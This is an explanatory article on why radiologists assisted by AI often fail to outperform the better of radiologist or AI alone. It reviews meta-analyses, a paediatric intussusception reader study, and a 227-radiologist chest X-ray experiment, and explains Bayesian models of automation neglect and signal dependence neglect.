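# Why radiologists working with AI can fail to beat the better of the two

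## The radiologist and the AI as a team: terms and yardsticks

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the body, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and ultrasound. Many hospitals now give their radiologists a second opinion from artificial intelligence (AI) software, usually a neural network trained on images with known diagnoses to recognise a particular disease. The radiologist looks at the scan and the software's output, then decides. In many experiments, the radiologist and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, and in some the radiologist gains nothing from the advice. One would expect the pair to do better than either alone, because they make mistakes on partly different scans. The apparent size of the shortfall depends heavily on what the pair is compared with, which varies between studies.

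### What the radiologist decides and what the AI shows

A radiologist's decision is usually about what should happen next. In lung screening, the radiologist looks for nodules (small spots, most of them harmless) on a CT scan, measures them, and judges whether the person needs another scan in a few months. In breast screening, the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. For a small child with abdominal pain, the decision may be whether to send the child for an ultrasound. Experiments tend to reduce these decisions to a yes or no, or to a rating of how suspicious the scan looks. They then score the answer against a diagnostic standard, which may be a biopsy result, the later course of the illness, a more reliable kind of imaging or the pooled judgment of experts.

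"AI advice" here means anything the AI shows the radiologist about a case. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) lists marks on suspicious areas, confidence scores, alerts that move an urgent scan up the worklist, flags raised after the radiologist has finished, and, in the newest systems, draft reports. Some products add a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing the regions that most influenced the software's output. An assisted reading is one in which the radiologist decides a case after seeing any of this advice.

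According to the same review, pairing radiologists with AI looks promising because the two have different strengths and their errors only partly overlap. Software picks up subtle patterns and does not tire over a long list of scans. Radiologists have context that the software lacks, such as the patient's history and symptoms. Human errors often come from fatigue, distraction or a failure to notice something, while AI errors tend to come from missing context or from images unlike those the software was trained on.

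### Reader studies and real care

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies. Researchers collect old scans with known diagnoses, ask a group of radiologists to read them without AI, wait some weeks (the "washout") so that memories of the cases fade, and ask the same radiologists to read them again with AI. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, reviewed eleven studies of lung-screening software covering 19,770 people. In eight, several readers read the same cases. Six included extra scans with nodules, because an ordinary sample would have contained too few. Radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start in some studies and only after making a first reading in others. Geppert and colleagues rated all eleven studies at high risk of bias.

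A trial in real care assigns patients, or the clinics that treat them, to have scans read with or without AI, then follows what happens to the patients. Less strict designs observe a system after a hospital has installed it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), an observational study, looked at AI for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The number of scans per radiologist doubled while diagnostic speed held steady, and patient mortality did not rise significantly. A reader study could not have found these results. Reader studies also don't reproduce the pressure of a working day, the usual rarity of disease or, in many cases, the patient's history.

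Most of the literature studies artificial settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that reader studies comparing AI with physicians offer limited insight into clinical usefulness. But reader studies are better than observations of ordinary care for finding where information gets lost. They can record what the radiologist would have decided alone, what the AI would have decided alone, and what the radiologist decided after seeing the AI's advice, all on the same scan and with the correct answer known. Ordinary care rarely provides all of this information, and patients whom everyone cleared may have no confirmed diagnosis for years.

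### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. Any reader can raise one by letting the other fall. For example, a radiologist who flags every scan has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Nearly everyone screened is healthy, so even a small loss of specificity affects many people. Geppert and colleagues found that AI assistance raised sensitivity for malignant nodules by 3 to 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 6 to 8 points. If 0.5% of those screened have cancer, AI assistance would find 150 to 750 more cancers per million screenings and send 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer for needless follow-up scans. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, does not show this trade-off. At that prevalence, a reader who called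 every scan healthy would miss every cancer and still be 99.5% accurate.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without depending on a single cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A reader with a high AUC ranks cases well but may still make poor decisions by setting the cut-off between "send home" and "investigate" in the wrong place. The AUC also requires graded ratings, because with only yes-or-no answers it is just the average of sensitivity and specificity.

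### Three yardsticks for a team

The easiest test for a team is to beat the radiologist alone, and many studies make only that comparison. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prostate MRI study in which 61 readers from 53 centres assessed 360 examinations. AI assistance raised their AUC from 0.882 to 0.916, but this comparison does not show whether the AI alone would have scored even higher.

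A harder test is whether the team beats the better partner, which is the radiologist alone or the AI alone, whichever scores higher on the chosen measure. A team that passes has achieved complementarity. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the easier test, improving on the human alone, proves little because a human can pass it by always following a more accurate AI, which leaves it unclear why the human is needed.

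The hardest test for a team is to match the best possible combination of the radiologist's and the AI's opinions. A team can do better than either alone and still leave much of their combined information unused.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between these tests. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge whether 100 scans are diseased or healthy. The radiologist misjudges 20 and the AI misjudges 15, including 5 scans that both misjudge. Both are therefore right on 70 scans and wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 25, where the AI is right on 15 and the radiologist on 10. If the team keeps every answer they agree on and tosses a coin for each of the rest, it gets 70 scans right plus, on average, half of the 25, for a total of 82.5. That is better than the radiologist's 80 but worse than the AI's 85.

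Always siding with the AI settles 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly, so the team must settle more than 15 correctly to beat the AI. A radiologist who sometimes overrides the AI must therefore be right in more than half of those overrides. Settling every disagreement correctly would bring the team to 95, but no real method is likely to achieve this, because neither partner's confidence reliably shows who is right.

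How much the team can gain depends on which errors the two share. If all 15 of the AI's errors fell among the radiologist's 20, the two would disagree on only 5 scans and the AI would be right on each of them, so no way of settling disagreements could lift the team above 85. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a general limit of this sort for partners whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often they are right. Once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold, combining their judgments gains nothing. The same mathematics applies to two humans, and the paper suggests that two physicians from one institution, with the same habits and the same kind of patients, may gain nothing from each other's second opinion.

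A team can therefore miss complementarity for two reasons, which Steyvers and Kumar separate. There may be nothing to gain, because one partner is far better and both make errors on the same cases. Or there may be something to gain, but the human misjudges when to rely on the AI. To tell these apart, they propose comparing the human's final decisions with a statistical combination of the two independent opinions. If the combination beats the better partner and the human does not, the two opinions contained useful information that the human didn't use.

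### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Teams scored well above the human alone (g = +0.64) but below the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By convention, −0.23 is a small effect.

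The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the tasks ranged far beyond medicine, so −0.23 is not an estimate for radiology. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The −0.23 figure does seem robust, since it held up when any single experiment or paper was removed, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that selective publication had produced it. They did find signs of selective publication for the +0.64 figure, so the average benefit to the human may be smaller than that.

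Much of the variation was associated with which partner was stronger. Where the human alone outperformed the AI alone, the team beat both (+0.46). Where the AI was stronger, the team did much better than the human alone (+0.74) but worse than the AI alone (−0.54), because people moved only part of the way towards the better opinion.

The example of the 100 scans doesn't explain this lopsidedness, because swapping the two partners' error counts still leaves the team needing to settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly to beat the stronger one. The difference must come from who settles them, which in over 95% of the systems was the human. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting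 fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. The lopsidedness probably also arises because a person who mostly sticks to their own opinion loses little when that opinion is better than the AI's, and a lot when it is worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, reports the same pattern. The team did better than the human alone (+0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because few experiments had also tested the AI by itself.

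In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. Effects averaged +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. The objection is fair, but the evidence for it is weak because neither average differs credibly from zero and none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose.

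Liu and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. According to the summary in Qian (2026), *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case on to the other. These findings point in the same direction as the broader analysis, though Qian's summary gives no effect sizes to compare.

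### Which partner is better? A test case

All of these averages depend on knowing which partner is better. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a reader study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), shows that this can be hard to determine. In intussusception, one stretch of a small child's bowel slides into the next, which can block the bowel and cut off its blood supply. Ultrasound detects the condition reliably, but not every hospital can provide it around the clock, and an ordinary abdominal X-ray often comes first. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could use the X-ray to identify the children who need an ultrasound.

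Two radiology trainees and one experienced paediatric radiologist read the X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition according to ultrasound. Six months later they reread the X-rays, this time with the AI's scores and heatmaps.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The radiologists with AI achieved complementarity on specificity, beating both the AI and their own results without it. On sensitivity, they fell far below the AI and did no better than they had without it. The AI caught about 40 of the 49 cases and raised 20 false alarms among the 109 other children, while the average radiologist with AI caught about 23 and raised about 8. If all correct answers count equally, the two are close, at roughly 129 out of 158 for the AI and 125 for the radiologist with AI.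 But a missed case can lead to the loss of part of the bowel, which is much worse than the unneeded ultrasound that follows a false alarm. For deciding who gets an ultrasound, the AI alone therefore looks like the better reader.

Even the specificity result is weaker than it looks. Most of the gain came from the first-year trainee, whose specificity rose from 55.0% to 92.7% while sensitivity fell from 59.2% to 51.0%. A stricter cut-off would also have raised the AI's own specificity while lowering its sensitivity. A fair comparison would set the AI to 93% specificity and measure how many cases it still caught.

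The AUC does not settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues report a pooled AUC of 79.2% for the radiologists with AI, not significantly different from the AI's 86.2%. Yet each individual radiologist with AI scored between 66.7% and 72.3%, significantly below the AI. The pooled figure is higher than any single reader's, probably because three yes-or-no answers per child add up to a finer scale than one. If so, it measures the three radiologists as a group, and hospitals do not usually have three radiologists read one X-ray. The individual figures are unfair to the radiologists because they compare yes-or-no answers with the AI's graded score. With only three readers, and the AI session always second, the study is weak evidence about whether AI assistance helps. It is good evidence that calling one partner better means little without naming the measure.

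### Communication breakdown

If the AI in that study caught about 40 cases and the average radiologist working with it caught about 23, then each radiologist missed, on average, about 17 or more sick children whom the AI had correctly flagged on the screen.

A communication breakdown occurs when useful information held by one partner fails to reach the final decision or is misused in it. The term does not imply a conversation. Most researchers in the field write instead about reliance or belief updating, and the process they describe can go wrong in three places.

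One problem is that the AI's advice can be unclear. In the intussusception study, the AI's cut-off was a score of about 0.30, so the researchers counted a child who scored 0.4 as a positive case when they graded the AI. A radiologist who took 0.4 at face value would have read it as "probably healthy". We don't know whether this happened, but it would help explain why sensitivity did not change. Heatmaps have a similar weakness, since they show where the software found its evidence, but the radiologist has to work out what that evidence was.

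Radiologists can also fail to use the AI's advice well, even when it is clear. The clearest example comes from outside radiology. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which physicians answered clinical consultations with the help of a language model. The transcripts showed that the physicians left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model actually did. In radiology, an experiment with 227 radiologists found that accurate advice did not improve their performance on average, and much of the later research tries to explain results of that kind. Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by dividing the cases between radiologist and AI or by combining the two opinions according to a rule.

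The last is the path from the radiologist to the AI, which most systems lack. The intussusception model takes only an X-ray scaled to 380 by 380 pixels. A doctor at the bedside may know that the child cries in waves, or may have felt a lump in the abdomen, both classic signs of the condition, but has no way to enter this into the model. The doctor can consider these signs only after the score has appeared, and has to guess how much to adjust the score for them.

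## An experiment with 227 radiologists: accurate advice, no average gain

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, compared with three in the intussusception study. They randomly varied which cases the radiologists read with AI advice. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists changed their answers in response to its advice, but on average their answers did not improve.

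Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) released the first version, under the same title, as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates such papers for comment without peer review. The August 2026 revision has the same main conclusions and the fullest set of checks.

### What the radiologists saw and what they answered

The cases were chest X-rays of 324 adults from Stanford University's health system, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with AI advice, the patient's clinical history, or both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the advice from that of the history and shows whether having one changes the value of the other.

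The advice came from CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. CheXpert estimates a probability for each of fourteen findings from the image alone. The AI gave the radiologists only those probabilities.

The clinical history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. This information can change how a radiologist interprets an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, while having no cough makes blood, and therefore cancer, more likely. The doctors' notes often gave little detail, however. Some described symptoms and listed the conditions the doctor was worried about, but one just read "Trauma".

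For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how probable it was. Labels along the slider, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", matched the usual wording of radiology reports. Unless a finding was clearly absent, the radiologist also said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The form covered 104 findings, but the main analysis uses two broad ones that the AI also assessed: airspace opacity (a cloudy area where the lung should contain air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal appearance of the heart or the space between the lungs).

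Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, set the diagnostic standard. They read all 324 cases with the clinical history and without AI. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated each participant's "deviation from the diagnostic standard", which is the distance between the participant's probability and 1 if the finding was present, or 0 if it was absent. A radiologist who gave a 30% chance to an absent finding was off by 0.30. A lower deviation is better.

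### Why one design was not enough

Radiologists differ a lot in skill and are expensive to hire. Comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have taken a very large number of them, so Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work both with and without AI. They used three designs because each has a weakness that another avoids.

In the first design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, in random order. No one saw the same case twice, so memory could not affect the results. But this design can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a given case changes after they see the advice.

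The second design allows that comparison. Its 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. However, a radiologist might remember the AI's prediction from an earlier session and use it in a reading that is supposed to be unaided.

The third design removes this risk. Its 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read the same 50 with it, so they had not yet seen the AI's prediction for a case when they read it unaided. However, every assisted reading was also a second look at the case, which might help by itself.

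For training, all the radiologists read about how the AI worked and how well it had performed, watched a video, looked at fifty example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. About 60% had used AI in radiology before. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

The first and third designs recruited radiologists from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The researchers paid these companies between $7.50 and $13.00 per case, and the companies also paid their radiologists per case. Some radiologists, chosen at random, could also win a $120 bonus, and their chance of winning rose the closer the probabilities they gave were to the standard. The 33 radiologists in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and were not paid for taking part.

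### Useful information on both sides

The AI's AUC, measured against the panel of five, was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most of the radiologists would have matched the panel more closely by copying the AI.

The radiologists nevertheless had information that the AI's predictions did not contain. Agarwal and colleagues grouped cases with similar AI predictions and looked at the probabilities that radiologists had given without seeing those predictions. In every group, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to the findings that the panel judged present than to those it judged absent.

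The researchers also fitted a simple statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the unaided radiologist's probability. Its AUC was 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. By Steyvers and Kumar's test, a radiologist and the AI had something to gain from working together, though perhaps not much. For airspace opacity alone, the AI beat 69% of the radiologists and the combination beat 71%. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the figures were 69% and 73%.

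Some of what the radiologists knew seems to have come from the clinical history. Seeing it reduced their average deviation from the standard by 4.0%, from 0.226 to about 0.217. This improvement is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that radiologists know something the AI does not.

### No gain on average

AI advice moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. But the advice did not measurably bring them closer to the panel on average, even though the AI was usually the better reader. It raised their deviation from the panel by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough that an average improvement of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with these data.

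Giving radiologists the clinical history as well did not change how useful the advice was. They took about 4% longer to read a case when they had the advice.

The AI's advice helped in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects cancelled out on average. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, its advice brought the radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When its prediction was uncertain, near the middle of the scale, its advice moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up. There were too few high predictions to tell much about their effect.

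AI advice helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but worsened the assessments of those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

These effects can cancel out. For example, a radiologist might assess two patients, neither of whom has an opacity. She gives the first a 50% chance of having one, then lowers it to 35% after seeing the AI's estimate of 5%, so her deviation from the truth falls by 0.15. She gives the second a 5% chance, then raises it to 20% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, so her deviation rises by 0.15. She moved towards the AI's estimate both times, but her average deviation is unchanged.

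The second kind of error had many chances to occur, because the panel judged only 14.7% of the findings present. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, though the finding was probably absent in most of these cases. Patel analysed the same data in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* and found a practical consequence: radiologists were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up when they had AI advice.

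### Why the harm points to a mistake

Harm in a recognisable group of cases is better evidence that the radiologists did something wrong than an average effect of zero, which worthless advice would also produce. A radiologist who knows how much each piece of evidence is worth can always disregard the AI, so having its advice should never make her decisions worse on average. A plausible but wrong prediction will sometimes mislead her. But if predictions of around 40% generally made her decisions worse, she would ignore them and do as well on those cases as she did without AI.

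Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists did not update their beliefs correctly. They define correct updating as following Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, with accurate beliefs about how reliable that evidence is.

The argument is sound for decisions when the harm from each kind of error is properly counted, but the deviation measure can get worse when a radiologist rightly changes her estimate. Suppose she gives each of 100 similar patients a 10% chance of disease. The AI's advice rightly persuades her to say 20%, and 20 of them turn out to be ill. Before the advice, her deviations added up to 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26. Afterwards they add up to 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32, a worse score even though she is better informed. A count of wrong decisions has a similar flaw, because a radiologist who thinks missing a disease is worse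 than a false alarm may sensibly accept more false alarms.

Worse scores on the AI's uncertain cases don't quite prove that the radiologists misused its advice, but a simulation provides more convincing evidence. Agarwal and colleagues used the data to estimate what a reader who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment would have said about each case. This simulated reader did much better with the AI's advice than the radiologists did without it. Where the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the simulated reader's probabilities were on average lower than those the radiologists had given unaided, whereas the real radiologists raised theirs when they saw the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to two errors: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own assessment.

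The results sorted by the radiologist's own confidence are harder to interpret, because people rarely give the same answer twice about the same X-ray. A radiologist who said 2% the first time will probably say slightly more the second time, with or without AI, and one who said 50% about a healthy patient will probably say less. This variation could explain some of the apparent harm to confident radiologists and some of the apparent help to unsure ones. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, deals with a related problem by measuring each radiologist's skill only on cases other than the one under study. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids the difficulty, because that prediction doesn't change between readings.

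### Is the panel's answer the right one?

The most serious objection to the experiment is that it measures agreement with five experts, who may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reply that nothing better was available. Most of these conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Where tests do exist, doctors order them mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious, so the results would not cover everyone. The researchers also argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses came closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists.

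They then repeated the analysis with other standards. Some apply a different rule to the same panel, and others replace the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, who read the cases without AI. The effects in the table are changes in deviation, so a negative number is an improvement. Each effect has a standard error of 0.003 or 0.004.

| Diagnostic standard | Radiologists whom the AI beat | Effect of AI advice | Effect of clinical history |
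|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, present if above 50% | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel, present if above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Panel's average probability, no cut-off | not reported | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

AI advice produces no worthwhile average gain under any of the changes. The best result is an improvement of 0.006, about 3% of the baseline, and the worst is a clear loss.

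The claim that the AI is better than most radiologists does not hold up as well, because it fails when the other participants set the standard. This failure may reflect the standard more than the AI. If most participants make the same mistake, a radiologist who also makes it counts as right and an AI that avoids it counts as wrong. Any radiologist who departs from the majority because of the AI's advice will also appear to be wrong, which probably helps explain the loss of 0.019.

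The benefit of the clinical history is also in doubt, because it disappears when the people setting the standard had not seen the history. The Mount Sinai panel had seen it, and radiologists who read the same notes may agree with the panel more often for that reason alone. The notes may well help radiologists find disease, but without an independent diagnosis to compare against, the experiment can't show whether the notes improved accuracy or only increased agreement with the panel.

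Every standard in the table also comes from people reading without AI. If the AI detected disease that no human could see on the X-ray, this would count as an error under every standard. The experiment could therefore have missed some real benefit from the advice, but that would not explain the benefit that, by the panel's standard, the radiologists could have gained from the advice but did not.

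### Memory, effort and the meaning of a probability

Memory of repeated cases does not seem to explain the results. In the second design, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The first design, which had no repeated cases, gave similar results. Agarwal and colleagues also ran an analysis using only the first condition each radiologist met in the first two designs, before any other condition could have influenced them. The estimate was again close to zero (+0.011), but it adds little evidence because its standard error was 0.018.

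Another possibility is that the radiologists didn't try very hard, since no patient's health depended on their answers. The $120 bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists who could win it seemed to move further towards the AI, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on how closely they followed the AI was not significant. A $120 prize is a weak stand-in for responsibility for a patient, but a comparison with real care is more reassuring. The radiologists who had originally read these X-rays at Stanford disagreed with the panel on 19.4% of the findings, and the participants disagreed with it at the same rate when they had the history and no AI.

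Participants may also have used the slider differently. One radiologist's 30% may mean the same as another's 15%, and on average they gave probabilities of 23% to findings that the panel judged present 14.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore replaced each probability with how often findings were present when that radiologist gave it. The average effect of AI advice was still zero, and the pattern of help and harm remained. But the effect of the clinical history shrank to −0.002, too small to distinguish from zero, which is a second reason to be cautious about the 4.0% improvement.

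The AI's probabilities may also have been badly calibrated, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. Agarwal and colleagues list an average AI prediction of about 0.31 in a check that the four conditions of the first design contained similar patients. They do not say which findings this average covers. If it covers the two main ones, the AI's probabilities were about twice as high as they should have been by the panel's standard, and a prediction of 40% corresponded to an actual chance well below 40%. The AI could still have had a high AUC, because AUC measures only how well it ranks cases.

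Radiologists who took such numbers at face value would have raised their estimates when they should have lowered them, and the training gave them some reason to do so. One comprehension question was whether an AI prediction of 80% means that the AI expects 80 cases out of 100 to have the condition. The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output, but the instructions do not mention showing them the correct answers. Part of the problem may therefore be that they misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI.

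### What the experiment leaves open

CheXpert dates from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as similar to the commercial products that followed, but a more accurate system might produce different results, either because it would make uncertain predictions less often or because the radiologist would have less to add. CheXpert also gave the radiologists only probabilities. A radiologist who sees "airspace opacity, 40%" does not know which part of the lung led to that number, so she cannot check whether it reflects something she has not noticed or a shadow she has already dismissed. A mark on the image might have helped. The researchers also say that their findings may not carry over to generative AI, which can write text such as draft reports.

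The experiment was also too short to show what radiologists learn from using the same system for months and finding out when it was wrong. It tested one kind of scan and could not measure what happened to patients. Only about 14% of the participants were based in the United States, although all the participants routinely read scans of American patients.

The effect of AI advice may also vary among radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of them did better with it.

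### One dataset, several papers

The researchers have published the readings as a dataset called Collab-CXR. In *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest known dataset in radiology for comparing human-AI teams with humans or AI alone. For each reading, it contains the radiologist's probability, the AI's prediction, the time taken and the five panel members' judgments. It also includes the radiologists' clicks and survey answers.

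Several later papers use data from this experiment. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) uses data from 140 of the radiologists to look for traits that predict who benefits from AI. Martin uses data from all 227 for a similar purpose. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses only the readings that the 159 radiologists in the first design made without clinical history, and studies when to consult the AI, the radiologist or both. Patel's analysis of follow-up recommendations also draws on the experiment.

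These papers can show whether a result depends on the method of analysis. Martin counts an answer as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the panel's, and includes fifteen findings instead of two. On this measure, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one fewer error per 190 judgments. Martin does not test whether this average difference could be due to chance. The sign of the effect evidently depends on the measure, but the effect is small either way.

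But the papers share the experiment's radiologists, its 324 patients and its AI, so they don't independently confirm its results. If CheXpert's probabilities were misleading or the panel was wrong about a case, the error would affect all of them. An independent test would need different radiologists reading different scans with another AI.

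## Two errors in combining the advice with one's own reading

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to test whether the radiologists had given the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own readings. To do this, they needed to know how much weight each prediction deserved, which they could calculate using probability theory. The calculation is easiest to follow in terms of odds.

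### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. If 20% of patients have the disease, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears in patients with the disease divided by how often it appears in patients without it.

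Suppose an AI estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of having the disease, and 40% of patients given that estimate do have it. The prediction raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.7. A ratio above 1 is evidence for disease, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The 20% base rate has log-odds of −1.39. The AI's prediction adds 0.98, which gives −0.41, or a probability of 40%. On this scale, giving a piece of evidence half its proper weight means adding half of its log-likelihood ratio.

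### When both opinions come from the same image

A radiologist should give a second opinion its full likelihood ratio only if it contains new evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Because the disease is rare, a flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. But if the AI looked for the same things as the physician and flagged exactly the same patients, its flag would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%.

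A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray fall between these extremes, since one faint shadow can raise both of their probability estimates. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the radiologists' unaided assessments were not independent of the AI's. Even among cases that the expert panel had judged the same way, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those that the AI also rated higher.

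How an AI prediction should change a radiologist's estimate thus depends on what she has already seen. Suppose she notices a faint shadow and gives the patient a 30% chance of disease, and the AI usually gives patients with such shadows about 45%. A prediction of 40% would be alarming for a patient picked at random, but it is slightly reassuring for this one. She therefore needs the prediction's likelihood ratio among patients who look like this to her.

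### The updating model

Agarwal and colleagues adapt a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study how people revise their beliefs:

> log-odds after advice = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (own log-odds before advice)

Here b is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight she gives to her own opinion. She updates correctly if both weights are 1 and she uses the likelihood ratio for patients who look alike to her. The formula has no separate term for the base rate because her own log-odds already include it. The formula describes how her answers change, and she need not calculate it in her head.

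In automation neglect, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading (b is smaller than d). In automation bias, she gives it too much (b is larger than d). If the two weights are equal but below 1, she favours neither source but treats both as weaker evidence than they are, so her answers move towards 50%.

Signal dependence neglect means using the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist reacts to the AI's 40% as if she knew nothing about the patient, although she has already seen the shadow that probably produced that number. Economists call a narrower version of this mistake correlation neglect.

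### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

Automation neglect on its own can waste good advice, but it can't make a radiologist's decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose she gives her own opinion its full weight (d = 1) and uses the right likelihood ratio, but gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves. She then moves a quarter of the way to the correct answer, measured in log-odds. If this takes her across the line between "no follow-up" and "follow-up", the correct answer lies even further across it, so she was right to change her mind. If she stops short of the line when she should have crossed it, she makes the same decision she would have made without the AI.

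A radiologist with automation bias gives the AI's advice too much weight, so she may move too far toward its answer and change her decision when she should have kept it.

Signal dependence neglect can do even more damage. If the likelihood ratio is above 1 for a random patient but below 1 for this patient, the radiologist raises her estimate when she should lower it. Even when both ratios are on the same side of 1, she may change her estimate too much.

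The proof that automation neglect is harmless requires d to be exactly 1, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate it at 0.88. They consider this close enough for the theory to be a useful guide, but the difference can matter. Suppose a radiologist follows up any finding with a probability above one third. If she starts at 32%, d = 0.88 would move her to 34% even if the AI's prediction added no information, and she would order a follow-up for no reason. This can't happen to a radiologist whose threshold is 50%, because shrinking her log-odds never moves her probability across 50%.

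### Two invented patients

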